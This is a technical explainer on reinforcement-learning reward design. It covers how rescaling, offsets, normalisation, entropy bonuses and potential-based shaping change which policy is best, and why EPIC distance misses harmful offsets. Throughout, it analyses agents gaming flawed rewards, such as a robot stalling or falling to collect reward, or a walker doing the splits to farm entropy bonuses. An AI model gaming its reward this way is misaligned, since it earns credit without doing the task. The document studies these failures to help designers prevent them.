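*CATNAV* (2026) builds its cost map with CLIPSeg, a model that uses CLIP to label regions of a picture. CLIPSeg estimates how strongly each pixel matches labels such as types of ground or obstacle. A pixel receives the risk cost of its label if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. In the example, the detour would then have no hazard cost. The designer could add a separate distance cost, and the planner would choose the detour whenever the hazard's cost exceeded that of four extra cells. The disadvantage is that a hazard also receives zero if the model's confidence doesn't exceed the threshold,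 so the planner may treat it as clear ground.

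## When does the scale of the score matter?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. This also holds when episodes end early, because the absorbing state's reward of zero stays zero. With r = 10s instead of r = s, the walking robot's returns are 45.5 for FINISH, 250 for STALL and 2 for CRASH, and their ranking is unchanged.

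In practice, designers often multiply only one part of the reward, or use a formula that both scales and shifts it. Many learning algorithms are also sensitive to the size of the rewards.

### When the score is one term among several

Designers often add a similarity score to a reward for the task itself, to guide the agent before its first success. Suppose the robot receives 1 for going through the door on the twentieth step, plus w times the raw score at every step. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

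FINISH: 0.99¹⁹ + 4.55w = 0.826 + 4.55w

STALL: 25w

FINISH is better only if w is below 0.826/20.45, or about 0.040.

| Weight w | FINISH | STALL | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.25 | FINISH |
| 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 | FINISH, barely |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 2.50 | STALL |
| 1 | 5.38 | 25.00 | STALL |

At w = 0.1, a frame of the robot walking adds only 0.025 to the reward, a fortieth of the reward for success. But a stalling robot collects that amount at every step, for a total of 2.5. The score was meant to lead the robot to the door, yet the robot now gets more reward for appearing to walk there than for arriving.

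For a success reward R, the condition is

w < R(1 − γ) / (γs)

The length of the walk cancels out, because a robot standing at the door has already collected the same rewards whether or not it goes through. This condition is equivalent to the earlier one for a success bonus, since 1/24.75 is 0.040.

If the added term is w(s − 1), the robot may crash instead. FINISH then beats CRASH only if w is below about 0.064, or about 0.008 if the door is 100 steps away.

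A weight w small enough to keep the similarity score from interfering with the task may give little guidance. At w = 0.01, a frame that scores 0.30 earns only 0.001 more than one that scores 0.20. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the score, avoids this limit on w in theory, but the size of the potential can still affect learning.

PyTorch's *Debugging RL* guide warns that larger rewards will dominate smaller ones and recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1. That isn't enough here, because STALL still has the higher return even though the reward of 0.25 for a walking frame and the success reward of 1 are both within that range.

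Changing the scale of one term can also change the sign of the total. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a simulated four-legged robot's reward at each step is its forward speed, minus small penalties for effort and impacts, plus a constant 0.05. The episode ends if the robot's body drops too low, and the constant is meant to discourage it from ending episodes early to escape the penalties. If a nearly motionless robot had penalties of 0.01 per step, its reward would be about 0.04 per step. Multiplying the penalties by ten would change that to about −0.05, and the robot would get more total reward by falling than by standing still.

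A smaller weight doesn't always solve the problem. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot receives its task reward only at the end of the episode but receives penalties throughout, and these are larger when it walks. Discounting reduces later penalties, so the robot gains by standing still first and walking later. If each of 20 walking steps adds a penalty of 0.02, the discounted total is 0.36 at the start of a 100-step episode but only 0.16 at the end. Halving the penalties would halve both totals and still favour delay. The designers added a separate penalty for stalling.

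### Rescaling that also moves zero

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score in a collection and divides by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. Both this and the z-score change the scale and the offset, but only the subtraction affects which of the robot's plans is best. As calculated earlier, FINISH is best only if the number subtracted is between about 0.2500 and 0.2529.

The table shows the returns when walking frames score 0.25, the fall scores 0.20, the range is 0.20 to 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.025.

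| Conversion | Walking frame | Fall | FINISH | STALL | CRASH | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.5 | 0 | 9.10 | 50 | 0 | STALL |
| z-score, average 0.24 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 7.28 | 40 | −1.6 | STALL |
| z-score, average 0.26 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −7.28 | −40 | −2.4 | CRASH |
| z-score, average 0.24, positive values set to 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | FINISH and STALL tie |
| z-score, average 0.26, negative values set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |
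| Sign of the raw score | 1 | 1 | 18.21 | 100 | 1 | STALL |

With min-max scaling, a reward falls below zero only if a new frame scores lower than every frame in the collection, so the agent has no reason to fail early, but it does have a reason to stall.

If the scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the z-scores are negative. An agent then gains by prolonging the episode if it can keep its scores above the average, and by ending it if it can't. So the incentive depends on which frames are used to compute the average. If they come from an untrained robot, a competent robot will mostly score above average and tend to stall. If they come from expert demonstrations, a beginner will mostly score below average and tend to end the episode early.

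Setting negative values to zero removes the reason to quit but also gives all below-average frames the same reward. Setting positive values to zero removes the reason to stall, but the agent may still quit to avoid negative rewards.

Training on Atari games often uses only the sign of each reward, −1, 0 or 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* warns that clipping rewards to a fixed range can produce qualitatively different behaviour. Taking the sign would be especially harmful for similarity scores, because within their usual positive band s would become a constant reward of 1 and s − 1 a constant reward of −1, leaving no information about the picture.

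Some software for legged robots clips only the total reward. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* guide shows code that adds up weighted rewards and penalties, leaving out any termination penalty, and raises a negative total to zero. Its *legged robot config* page lists this setting as on by default. With it on, a robot can't gain by falling early to escape penalties.

The same code multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, so that rewards per second don't depend on how often the robot acts. This includes the weight of the termination penalty, although the robot falls only once per episode. At 50 steps per second, a termination weight of −10 becomes −0.2. A reward with a weight of 1 adds at most 0.02 per step, so ten steps of full reward offset the penalty.

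Clipping the total also hides differences between bad steps. If the positive terms add up to 0.5, penalties of 0.6 and 0.9 both give a total of zero. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) instead multiplies the positive part by an exponential that shrinks as the penalties grow. With a factor of exp(−p²) for a penalty p, for example, the two rewards would be 0.35 and 0.22. The total stays positive, so ending the episode early still brings no benefit, and smaller penalties still give a higher reward.

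### Subtracting a running average

Many training programs normalise rewards with statistics that they update as the agent learns. Subtracting the running average reward can help a great deal in tasks that never end. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a loop of three states in which one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states (their expected returns) are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average from every reward lowers these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between them stay the same, but the learning program no longer has to estimate a large number that all the states share.

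Similarity scores have the same problem. If every frame scores about 0.25, every state in an endless task has a value of about 25. Choosing a frame that scores 0.05 higher on the next step changes the return by only 0.2 per cent. Multiplying every score by 10 would leave that percentage unchanged, but subtracting 0.25 from every score would remove the value that all states share.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a continuing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. They ran five versions of the task, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action, behaved very differently across the versions, but Q-learning with centred rewards behaved similarly in all of them.

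They warn against applying the method directly to episodic tasks. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. Every policy is then equally good, including those that never reach the goal. In some of the continuing tasks that Wan and colleagues used, simulated robots received a penalty of 10 for each fall and then started again, so they kept receiving rewards after a fall.

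In an episodic task, the running average is an offset that depends on the agent's recent behaviour. Suppose the robot's 20 frames on the way to the door rise evenly from 0.20 to 0.30, a stalling robot then keeps earning 0.30, and the fall scores 0.20. After subtracting the running average, the returns are:

| Running average | FINISH | STALL | CRASH | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 9.06 | 0 | STALL |
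| 0.25 | −0.03 | 4.06 | −0.05 | STALL |
| 0.30 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.10 | CRASH |

A robot that mostly falls has an average score near 0.20, which makes stalling the best plan. As it learns to stall, the average rises towards 0.30. Walking to the door then gives less total reward than falling, so the robot goes back to falling and the average drops again. The robot could keep alternating between stalling and falling. No experiment here shows such a cycle, and a slowly changing average might prevent it, but FINISH isn't the best plan at any of these averages.

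*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) centres and rescales a learned reward after each round of training, on the grounds that multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. That isn't generally true in a game that the agent can end early.

*TAAC* (2021) uses running z-scores, limited to a fixed range, for most of its tasks. It doesn't use them for locomotion, which it found "extremely sensitive to reward definition". If the robots could end their episodes by falling, a changing offset is one possible cause of this sensitivity.

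### What common libraries do

Software libraries use "reward normalisation" for two different operations. Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning tasks and tools, divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted return. A comment in its source code mentions normalising with the running mean, but the code doesn't subtract it. In Gymnasium's example, the average reward changes from −0.034 to −0.160, so it grows in magnitude but stays negative. Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, does the same division in its VecNormalize wrapper and then clips the result. Lagom, a smaller library, has a warning in its source code against subtracting the mean.

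Other libraries do subtract the mean. imitation's *Reward Networks* guide describes a wrapper for learned rewards that subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the imitation source code documents this difference from VecNormalize. PyTorch's *VecNorm* standardises both observations and rewards by default. Its replacement, *VecNormV2*, requires the programmer to choose which values to standardise.

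| Tool | Subtracts the mean reward? | Limits the result by default? | Keeps the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's NormalizeReward | no | no | yes |
| Stable-Baselines3's VecNormalize | no | to ±10 | yes |
| lagom's VecStandardizeReward | no | to ±10 | yes |
| imitation's NormalizedRewardNet with RunningNorm | yes | no | no |
| PyTorch's VecNorm and VecNormV2, applied to rewards | yes | no | no |

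Standardising rewards can change their sign. In a pendulum example in the VecNormV2 documentation, every original reward is negative, but standardising turns one reward of −0.0920 into 0.2201. This is harmless in the pendulum task because the task cannot end early. If the agent could end the task early, a step that was worse than stopping would become better than stopping.

The moving average in the older VecNorm has a default decay of 0.99, so it depends mostly on the last hundred or so updates. VecNormV2 defaults to 0.9999, which extends this to roughly the last 10,000. With the older default, the offset could change noticeably within a single long episode.

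Dividing by a running deviation is safer, but it can still change the best policy. If the programmer normalises the similarity score and then adds a fixed success reward, the score's effective weight w changes with the deviation. For example, if the deviation falls from 10 to 1, w increases tenfold.

The limit of 10 can also remove the effect of a success bonus. Finishing is the robot's best plan only if its last reward exceeds the 25 it could earn by stalling from then on. After rewards are divided by a deviation σ, the last reward must exceed 25/σ. If σ is below 2.5, the required reward is above the limit of 10, so no bonus can make finishing the best plan.

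### Algorithms that reward randomness

Some algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the agent maximises

r + αγH

at each step, where H is the entropy of its policy in the next state, a measure of how widely its actions vary, and α is the bonus's weight. Doubling r while keeping α fixed has the same effect on the best policy as halving α, so the scale of the reward determines how random that policy is.

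Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to scores of 0.20 and 0.25. With an entropy bonus weighted by α, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 0.2, it picks the higher-scoring action 56 per cent of the time. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 92 per cent. SAC usually adjusts α during training to reach a target entropy, which can partly compensate for the reward's scale.

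The bonus also acts as an offset, because the agent receives it only until the episode ends. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, receives −0.05 per step, and can end the episode early only by reaching the other end. With α fixed at 0.2, a fully random policy receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which brings the total to about 0.09, so the agent gains by never finishing. In nine training runs, SAC with a fixed α made hardly any progress. When SAC could adjust α, it eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly than versions without the offset.

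Yu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a two-legged walking robot. The robot could earn 300 in total by moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. It learned to do the splits and stay in place, which prolonged its episodes and let it collect more entropy bonuses. It was still doing this after 2 million steps, although the bonus had become very small by then.

Entropy can also be negative for continuous actions. The entropy of one motor's commands is 0.69 if they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, but −0.69 if they are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. Changing the units of the motor commands can therefore turn a reward for staying alive into a penalty.

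For a robot with several motors that act independently, the entropies add up. Ten motors with commands spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a total entropy of 6.9, so at α = 0.2 the entropy bonus is about 1.39 per step. With r = s − 1, a walking step earns −0.75 from the score but about 0.64 once the bonus is added. While its policy stays that random, the robot gains by stalling, although the designer would expect it to crash. An offset chosen to make FINISH the best plan would fail in the same way, because the range of offsets that do so is only 0.003 wide.

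Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACZero subtracts the bonus's running average from the bonus and leaves the task reward unchanged. SACLite removes the bonus from the estimates of future return but still encourages randomness when it updates the policy. Both worked well on the chain, and SACLite did better than SACZero on the harder version of the walking task. Yu and colleagues note that any bonus the learning program generates, such as one for visiting unfamiliar states, could cause the same problem in episodic tasks.

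### How scale and offset affect learning speed

Changing the reward can make the best policy easier or harder to find, even when that policy stays the same. Multiplying rewards by 10, for example, makes the learning program's errors and updates larger, much as a higher learning rate would.

An offset affects how the agent explores. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) covers algorithms that use a neural network to estimate the return from each action. The network's first estimates are usually near zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the true returns, so these estimates are too high. When the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls, and untried actions look better. Adding a constant instead makes the agent favour familiar actions.

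Sun and colleagues tested constant reward shifts on MountainCar and four MiniGrid navigation tasks. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped DQN, a standard algorithm, explore. A positive curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations made DQN do worse than with no bonus, but the bonus helped once they shifted it below zero. In offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data and can't test an action that looks promising, the effect was the opposite, and adding a constant improved performance while subtracting a constant reduced it.

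Sun and colleagues treat the shift as leaving the best policy unchanged. But in MountainCar, subtracting 0.5 also adds a direct incentive to reach the flag sooner, so better exploration may not explain the whole improvement.

These results suggest that the raw cosine is a poor reward for exploration. An untrained network estimates the return from stalling at about zero, when it is actually 25. As the agent learns, familiar actions will look much better than untried ones, even if the resulting pictures match the sentence no better.

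## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduces the problem to a few positions leading to a goal. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. A trip forward and back then gives a total of 1, and without discounting the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the trip forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for each backward move, the trip gives a total of −2, as it did originally.

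### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a balance of this kind always works. A designer can add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and the best policies stay the same. Φ (phi), the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ must be the discount factor that the agent uses. In the bicycle example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position. This addition is potential-based shaping.

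The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Giving high potentials to useless states may slow learning, but the best policy for the shaped reward is still the best policy for the original reward.

Klassen's conditions require the task to have a finite number of states and actions. If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually lead to an absorbing state that gives zero reward, because otherwise the returns might not be finite. The potential of that state must be 0.

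Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer doesn't know the task's dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each next state). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state this more precisely in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where they say that for any other addition there is some reward and some set of dynamics for which none of the original best policies remains best.

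Other additions can be harmless in a particular task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that if a task never ends and the designer knows the dynamics, any addition with the same expected value for every action in every state leaves the best policy unchanged. A constant offset is the simplest example.

Even a small departure from the formula removes the guarantee. Fan and colleagues' progress reward for Minecraft, for instance, leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals potential-based shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With a potential of 0.30 and γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 0.003 for every step it spends in that state. If it stays there forever, the extra reward adds up to 0.30 after discounting, as much as the potential.

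### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof that shaping is safe takes a few lines. Over three steps, after discounting, the added rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential that the agent gains on one step is exactly what it loses on the next. Only the first and last potentials survive, so over T steps shaping changes the return by

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In an episode that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the term it multiplies, as long as the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The cancellation holds for each possible sequence of states, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

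Shaping can still give a positive reward for going round a loop. An agent that leaves a state with potential −0.25 and returns to it ten steps later collects about 0.024 in discounted shaping rewards. But whatever the agent does after first leaving that state, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.25 over an endless episode, so the loop only brings part of that sum forward. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that loops earn no shaping reward: single steps and even whole loops can earn some, but the agent can't raise its total by looping.

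### Why the potential must be zero at termination

When an episode terminates after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return because no later step subtracts it. Its size depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

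Raw cosines cause a milder version of this problem, because they are positive almost everywhere, including in pictures of failure. Suppose the walking robot's potential is its similarity score, which rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.30 at the door, 20 steps away, and a fall scores 0.20. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards add up to:

| Plan | Raw score as the terminal potential | Zero as the terminal potential |
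|---|---|---|
| FINISH | 0.045 | −0.200 |
| STALL | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| CRASH | −0.002 | −0.200 |

With raw scores, falling at once gives a total 0.198 higher than stalling, which is γ times the fall's potential. Setting the potential to zero at every termination makes the three totals equal. Shaping then gives the robot no reason to fall, but also no lasting reason to go through the door, so that reason has to come from the task's own reward.

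A success reward may be too small to keep the best policy unchanged when terminal potentials are not zero. Suppose the door is 200 steps away and reaching it gives a reward of 1. On the task reward alone, FINISH returns 0.135 and the other plans return 0. Adding shaping with raw terminal scores gives −0.024 for FINISH and −0.002 for CRASH, so the robot's best plan is to fall. Setting the terminal potentials to zero gives −0.065 for FINISH and −0.200 for CRASH, which restores the original gap of 0.135.

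Two shortcuts don't work. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ once proposed, leaves the potential of the state just before the end in the total, and that potential can differ between endings. A robot that falls on its first step would then receive no shaping reward, which is still better than the −0.20 for stalling. Giving every terminal state the same positive potential is safe without discounting, as Grześ shows, but with discounting an earlier ending keeps more of the potential. If the fall and the doorway both had a potential of 0.25, the fall would keep 0.248 and the 20-step walk 0.204.

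*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) follows the zero rule for potentials from a vision-language model and notes that the guarantee still holds even if the potential changes during training.

Grześ applies the rule to time limits as well, as do Müller and Kudenko. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also sets the potential to zero at the last step of an episode, whenever that comes. The state where one episode ends can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

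Whether the last potential should be zero at truncation depends on the learning program. If the program counts nothing after the time limit, the last potential must be zero, for the same reason as at termination. But many programs add an estimate of the return the agent could still have collected. In a shaped task, that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential, so the state should keep its normal potential. Choosing wrongly does less damage in long episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses a limit of 324 steps, after which the leftover can't exceed γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or under 4 per cent of it when γ = 0.99.

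### An offset is a constant potential

The theorem also gives the exact condition under which an offset is harmless. If every state has the same potential Φ, the shaping reward is γΦ − Φ at every step. To make this equal to a constant c, one needs

Φ = c / (γ − 1)

For c = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the potential Φ is −25, and the shaping reward at each ordinary step is −24.75 + 25 = 0.25. Müller and Kudenko use this identity to bring offsets under the theorem, including its rule that the potential must be 0 at termination. The shaping reward at the last step is therefore 0 − (−25) = 25, whereas an ordinary offset would add 0.25. In general, an offset of c leaves the best policy unchanged only if the terminating step adds c/(1 − γ).

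That reward replaces everything the agent would have received from the offset by continuing for ever. It has the same effect as giving a reward of c at every step in the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues' method learns the absorbing-state reward from demonstrations.

The raw cosine is the reward s − 0.25 with an offset of 0.25. In the original version of the walking example, where all walking frames score 0.25 and the fall scores 0.20, the returns are:

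| Plan | s − 0.25 | s | s, plus 24.75 at any termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINISH | 0 | 4.55 | 25.00 |
| STALL | 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| CRASH | −0.05 | 0.20 | 24.95 |

With the extra reward at termination, the offset raises all three returns for s − 0.25 by exactly 25. Without that reward, the offset adds 25 to the return of STALL, 4.55 to FINISH and 0.25 to CRASH.

A neutral offset preserves whatever behaviour the reward already favoured, even if that behaviour is unwanted. If a designer starts with r = s, which favours STALL, and subtracts 1 neutrally, the last step of every terminated episode must carry an offset of −100. The returns become −95.45 for FINISH, −75 for STALL and −99.80 for CRASH, so STALL still has the highest return. To favour reaching the door, the designer has to treat success and failure differently, for example by giving a bonus only at the door.

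General statements of the theorem can obscure this condition. For example, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* allows potential-based shaping "up to the standard positive affine transformation of reward", which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Adding the constant leaves the best policy unchanged if it is also added to the reward in the absorbing state, but most software keeps that reward at zero.

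Sun and colleagues argue that an offset b doesn't affect the best policy because it adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action. Müller and Kudenko point out that this assumes the offsets never stop. With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, the value of every action would fall by 50 and the ranking would stay the same. But the value of an action that ends the episode falls by only 0.5, so the ranking can change. Sun and colleagues' claim about the best policy therefore holds only where episodes can't end early or where the terminating step carries a further penalty, which is 49.5 in this example. Their argument that offsets affect exploration doesn't depend on this assumption.

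### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, identified the change exactly for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The gap between the two is the error:

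r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Suppose one agent receives a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. A second agent receives no shaping reward, but its estimates for each state s start higher by Φ(s). On the first update, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's error. The second agent's error includes the same extra term because its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) at s′ and Φ(s) at s. Both agents therefore adjust their estimates equally, and the same holds for every later update if they have the same experiences.

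Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most methods for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two agents also behave alike. These methods include always taking the highest-valued action, and usually taking it but occasionally acting at random.

This equivalence also shows why terminal potentials must be zero. A learning program sets the value of a terminal state to zero and never updates it, so any other starting value there would be a permanent error.

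By the same argument, adding a neutral offset of 0.25 with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to lowering all the starting estimates by 25. Low starting estimates make an agent stick with familiar actions. Wiewiora warns that in goal-reaching tasks, this can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high starting estimates and deterministic dynamics, the time grows only polynomially.

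The equivalence is exact when the program stores a separate estimate for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights between states, so it has no table of starting values to raise, but the same reasoning still roughly describes what shaping does. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, although the best policy stays the same.

### How a neutral change can mislead learning

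Müller and Kudenko studied how quickly agents learn when a designer adds a constant to the potential. The first update to an action raises its estimate only if

r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r′ is the shaped reward and Q₀ is the starting estimate. If this condition holds for moves in the wrong direction, the agent repeats them. If it fails for moves in the right direction, the agent avoids them. To prevent both, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), where b is a constant they call the bias. This adds b to each ordinary reward and b/(1 − γ) to the last one. To cancel the effect of the ordinary step reward r and the starting estimate, they recommend

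b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The first test used a grid where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The potential was based on the true distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, only the recommended bias led the agent to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The other biases didn't change which policy was best, but the agents using them made no progress.

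When the agent instead received −1 at every step, the recommended bias worked in some runs and failed in others. With starting estimates of zero, the bias is 1, which adds 20 to the reward for an episode's last step at the grid's discount factor of 0.95. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the limit of 250 steps, so an agent that ran out of time received the 20 wherever it was. Some agents kept returning to a place where this had happened and never learned to reach the goal. The agent's state contained its position but not the time, so it could easily associate the 20 with the place.

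In CartPole, where an agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls, Müller and Kudenko used the pole's angle as the potential and trained a neural network with DQN. Biases of zero or below helped the agent learn faster and better than without shaping. With any positive bias, performance stayed close to zero.

The returns show how a neutral change can have this effect. This example ignores the pole's angle and the time limit, and uses Müller and Kudenko's value for this task, γ = 0.99. Without the bias, dropping the pole at once returns 1 and balancing it for ever returns 100. A bias of 1 raises each ordinary reward to 2 and adds 100 to the last one, so the returns become 101 and 200. Balancing is still better by 99. But an agent whose estimates start near zero receives the 101 as soon as it drops the pole, whereas it can discover the 200 only by revising its estimates over many steps.

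MountainCar gave the opposite result. The car receives −1 per step until it reaches the flag, and the potential was its speed. It reliably learned to reach the flag only with biases of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best. A bias of 1 adds 100 to the last step, as it does in CartPole, where this bonus draws the agent towards failure. In MountainCar the bonus draws the car towards its goal, because an episode terminates only when the car reaches the flag. Müller and Kudenko didn't see the car get stuck at states where the time limit had stopped it, although the limit was only 200 steps.

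*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a similar example without any bias. An agent crosses a room that contains lava, and its potential is minus its distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. All potentials are negative and termination resets the potential to zero, so ending the episode always earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying in the lava and reaching the goal both earn a discounted shaping total of 1, so only the task reward distinguishes them. An agent that has seldom reached the goal may not have learned that distinction yet.

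Positive potentials avoid that reward for dying, but they penalize the step that reaches success. If the robot's score is 0.295 just before it goes through the door, the last step has a shaping reward of −0.295. Müller and Kudenko show that, for success to look good and failure to look bad on the first update, the potential must lie between r − (1 − γ)Q₀ and r_g − (1 − γ)Q₀, where r_g is the reward for success and r is the reward otherwise. With a success reward of 1, no other rewards and starting estimates of zero, any potential between 0 and 1 qualifies. If there is no success reward, the two limits are equal and no potential qualifies.

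### Why EPIC distance misses a harmful offset

A designer could look for a bad reward by comparing it with a trusted one before training anything. Gleave and colleagues devised EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, for this purpose. It measures the distance between two rewards while ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. The first step is to remove any potential-based shaping from each reward R by computing

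C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E means the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ (rho) between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions, which are moves from one state to the next. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

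The first step removes any constant offset, because adding c to R changes C by c + γc − c − γc = 0. Even without that step, the correlation would be unaffected by an offset or a positive scale factor.

The walking robot's rewards s, s − 0.252 and s − 1 are therefore all at EPIC distance 0 from one another, although their best plans are STALL, FINISH and CRASH respectively. The distance between s and 1 − s is 1, so EPIC would detect a designer's failure to reverse the sign of a cost, but not the choice of a wrong offset.

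Gleave and colleagues explicitly assume a task that never ends, where ignoring offsets is correct. Later descriptions can omit this assumption. For example, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC invariant to scale, shift and shaping, and describes all three as "policy-preserving transformations".

Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC to judge CLIP rewards. Their reward depends only on the state that the agent reaches, and for such rewards the first step merely subtracts an average. The distance then depends only on the correlation between the CLIP score and a label that is 1 for goal states and 0 for all others:

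ρ = (σ_label / σ_score) × (average score of goal states − average score of other states)

where σ (sigma) is a standard deviation. An offset raises both averages equally and cancels. If half of a sample consisted of Neece and colleagues' matched roadwork pictures and half of their mismatched ones, ρ would be about 0.61 and the distance about 0.44, for s and s − 1 alike.

Rocamonde and colleagues write that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation", the ρ in this formula. Their episodes couldn't end early, so the offset was harmless. If their humanoid could have ended an episode by falling, a low EPIC distance would not have shown whether the reward favoured falling. Even with fixed-length episodes, the distance was only a rough guide to success. It decreased smoothly as the CLIP model got larger, but the success rate for kneeling was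 0 per cent with the three smaller models and 100 per cent with the largest.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward is at most a fixed multiple of the EPIC distance, so at distance zero the loss should be zero. The robot example does not contradict this, because the proof requires the sample to include every transition that the best policies make. After an episode ends, those transitions include steps in the absorbing state, where the reward stays at 0 while all other rewards shift.

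Their experiments show that a distance computed from a sample can miss a large difference between two rewards. They built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the true goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random behaviour and 0.00005 on data from an expert, because neither behaviour often reached the false goal. On a mixture of the two behaviours, the distance was 0.397.

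Adding absorbing steps to the sample makes the distance sensitive to the offset. Suppose 45 per cent of the sampled transitions lead to walking frames with a score of 0.25, 5 per cent lead to falls with a score of 0.20, and 50 per cent are steps in the absorbing state with a reward of 0. The distance between s and s − 1 then rises from 0 to 0.998, and the distance between s and s − 0.252 rises to 0.78.

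Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to EPIC that compares the returns of whole episodes. For FINISH, STALL and CRASH, the returns under s and under s − 1 are almost perfectly negatively correlated, giving a distance of nearly 1. But this method can report large differences between equivalent rewards when episodes start in different states, because shaping subtracts a different Φ(s₀) from each return. In one of their tests, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56.

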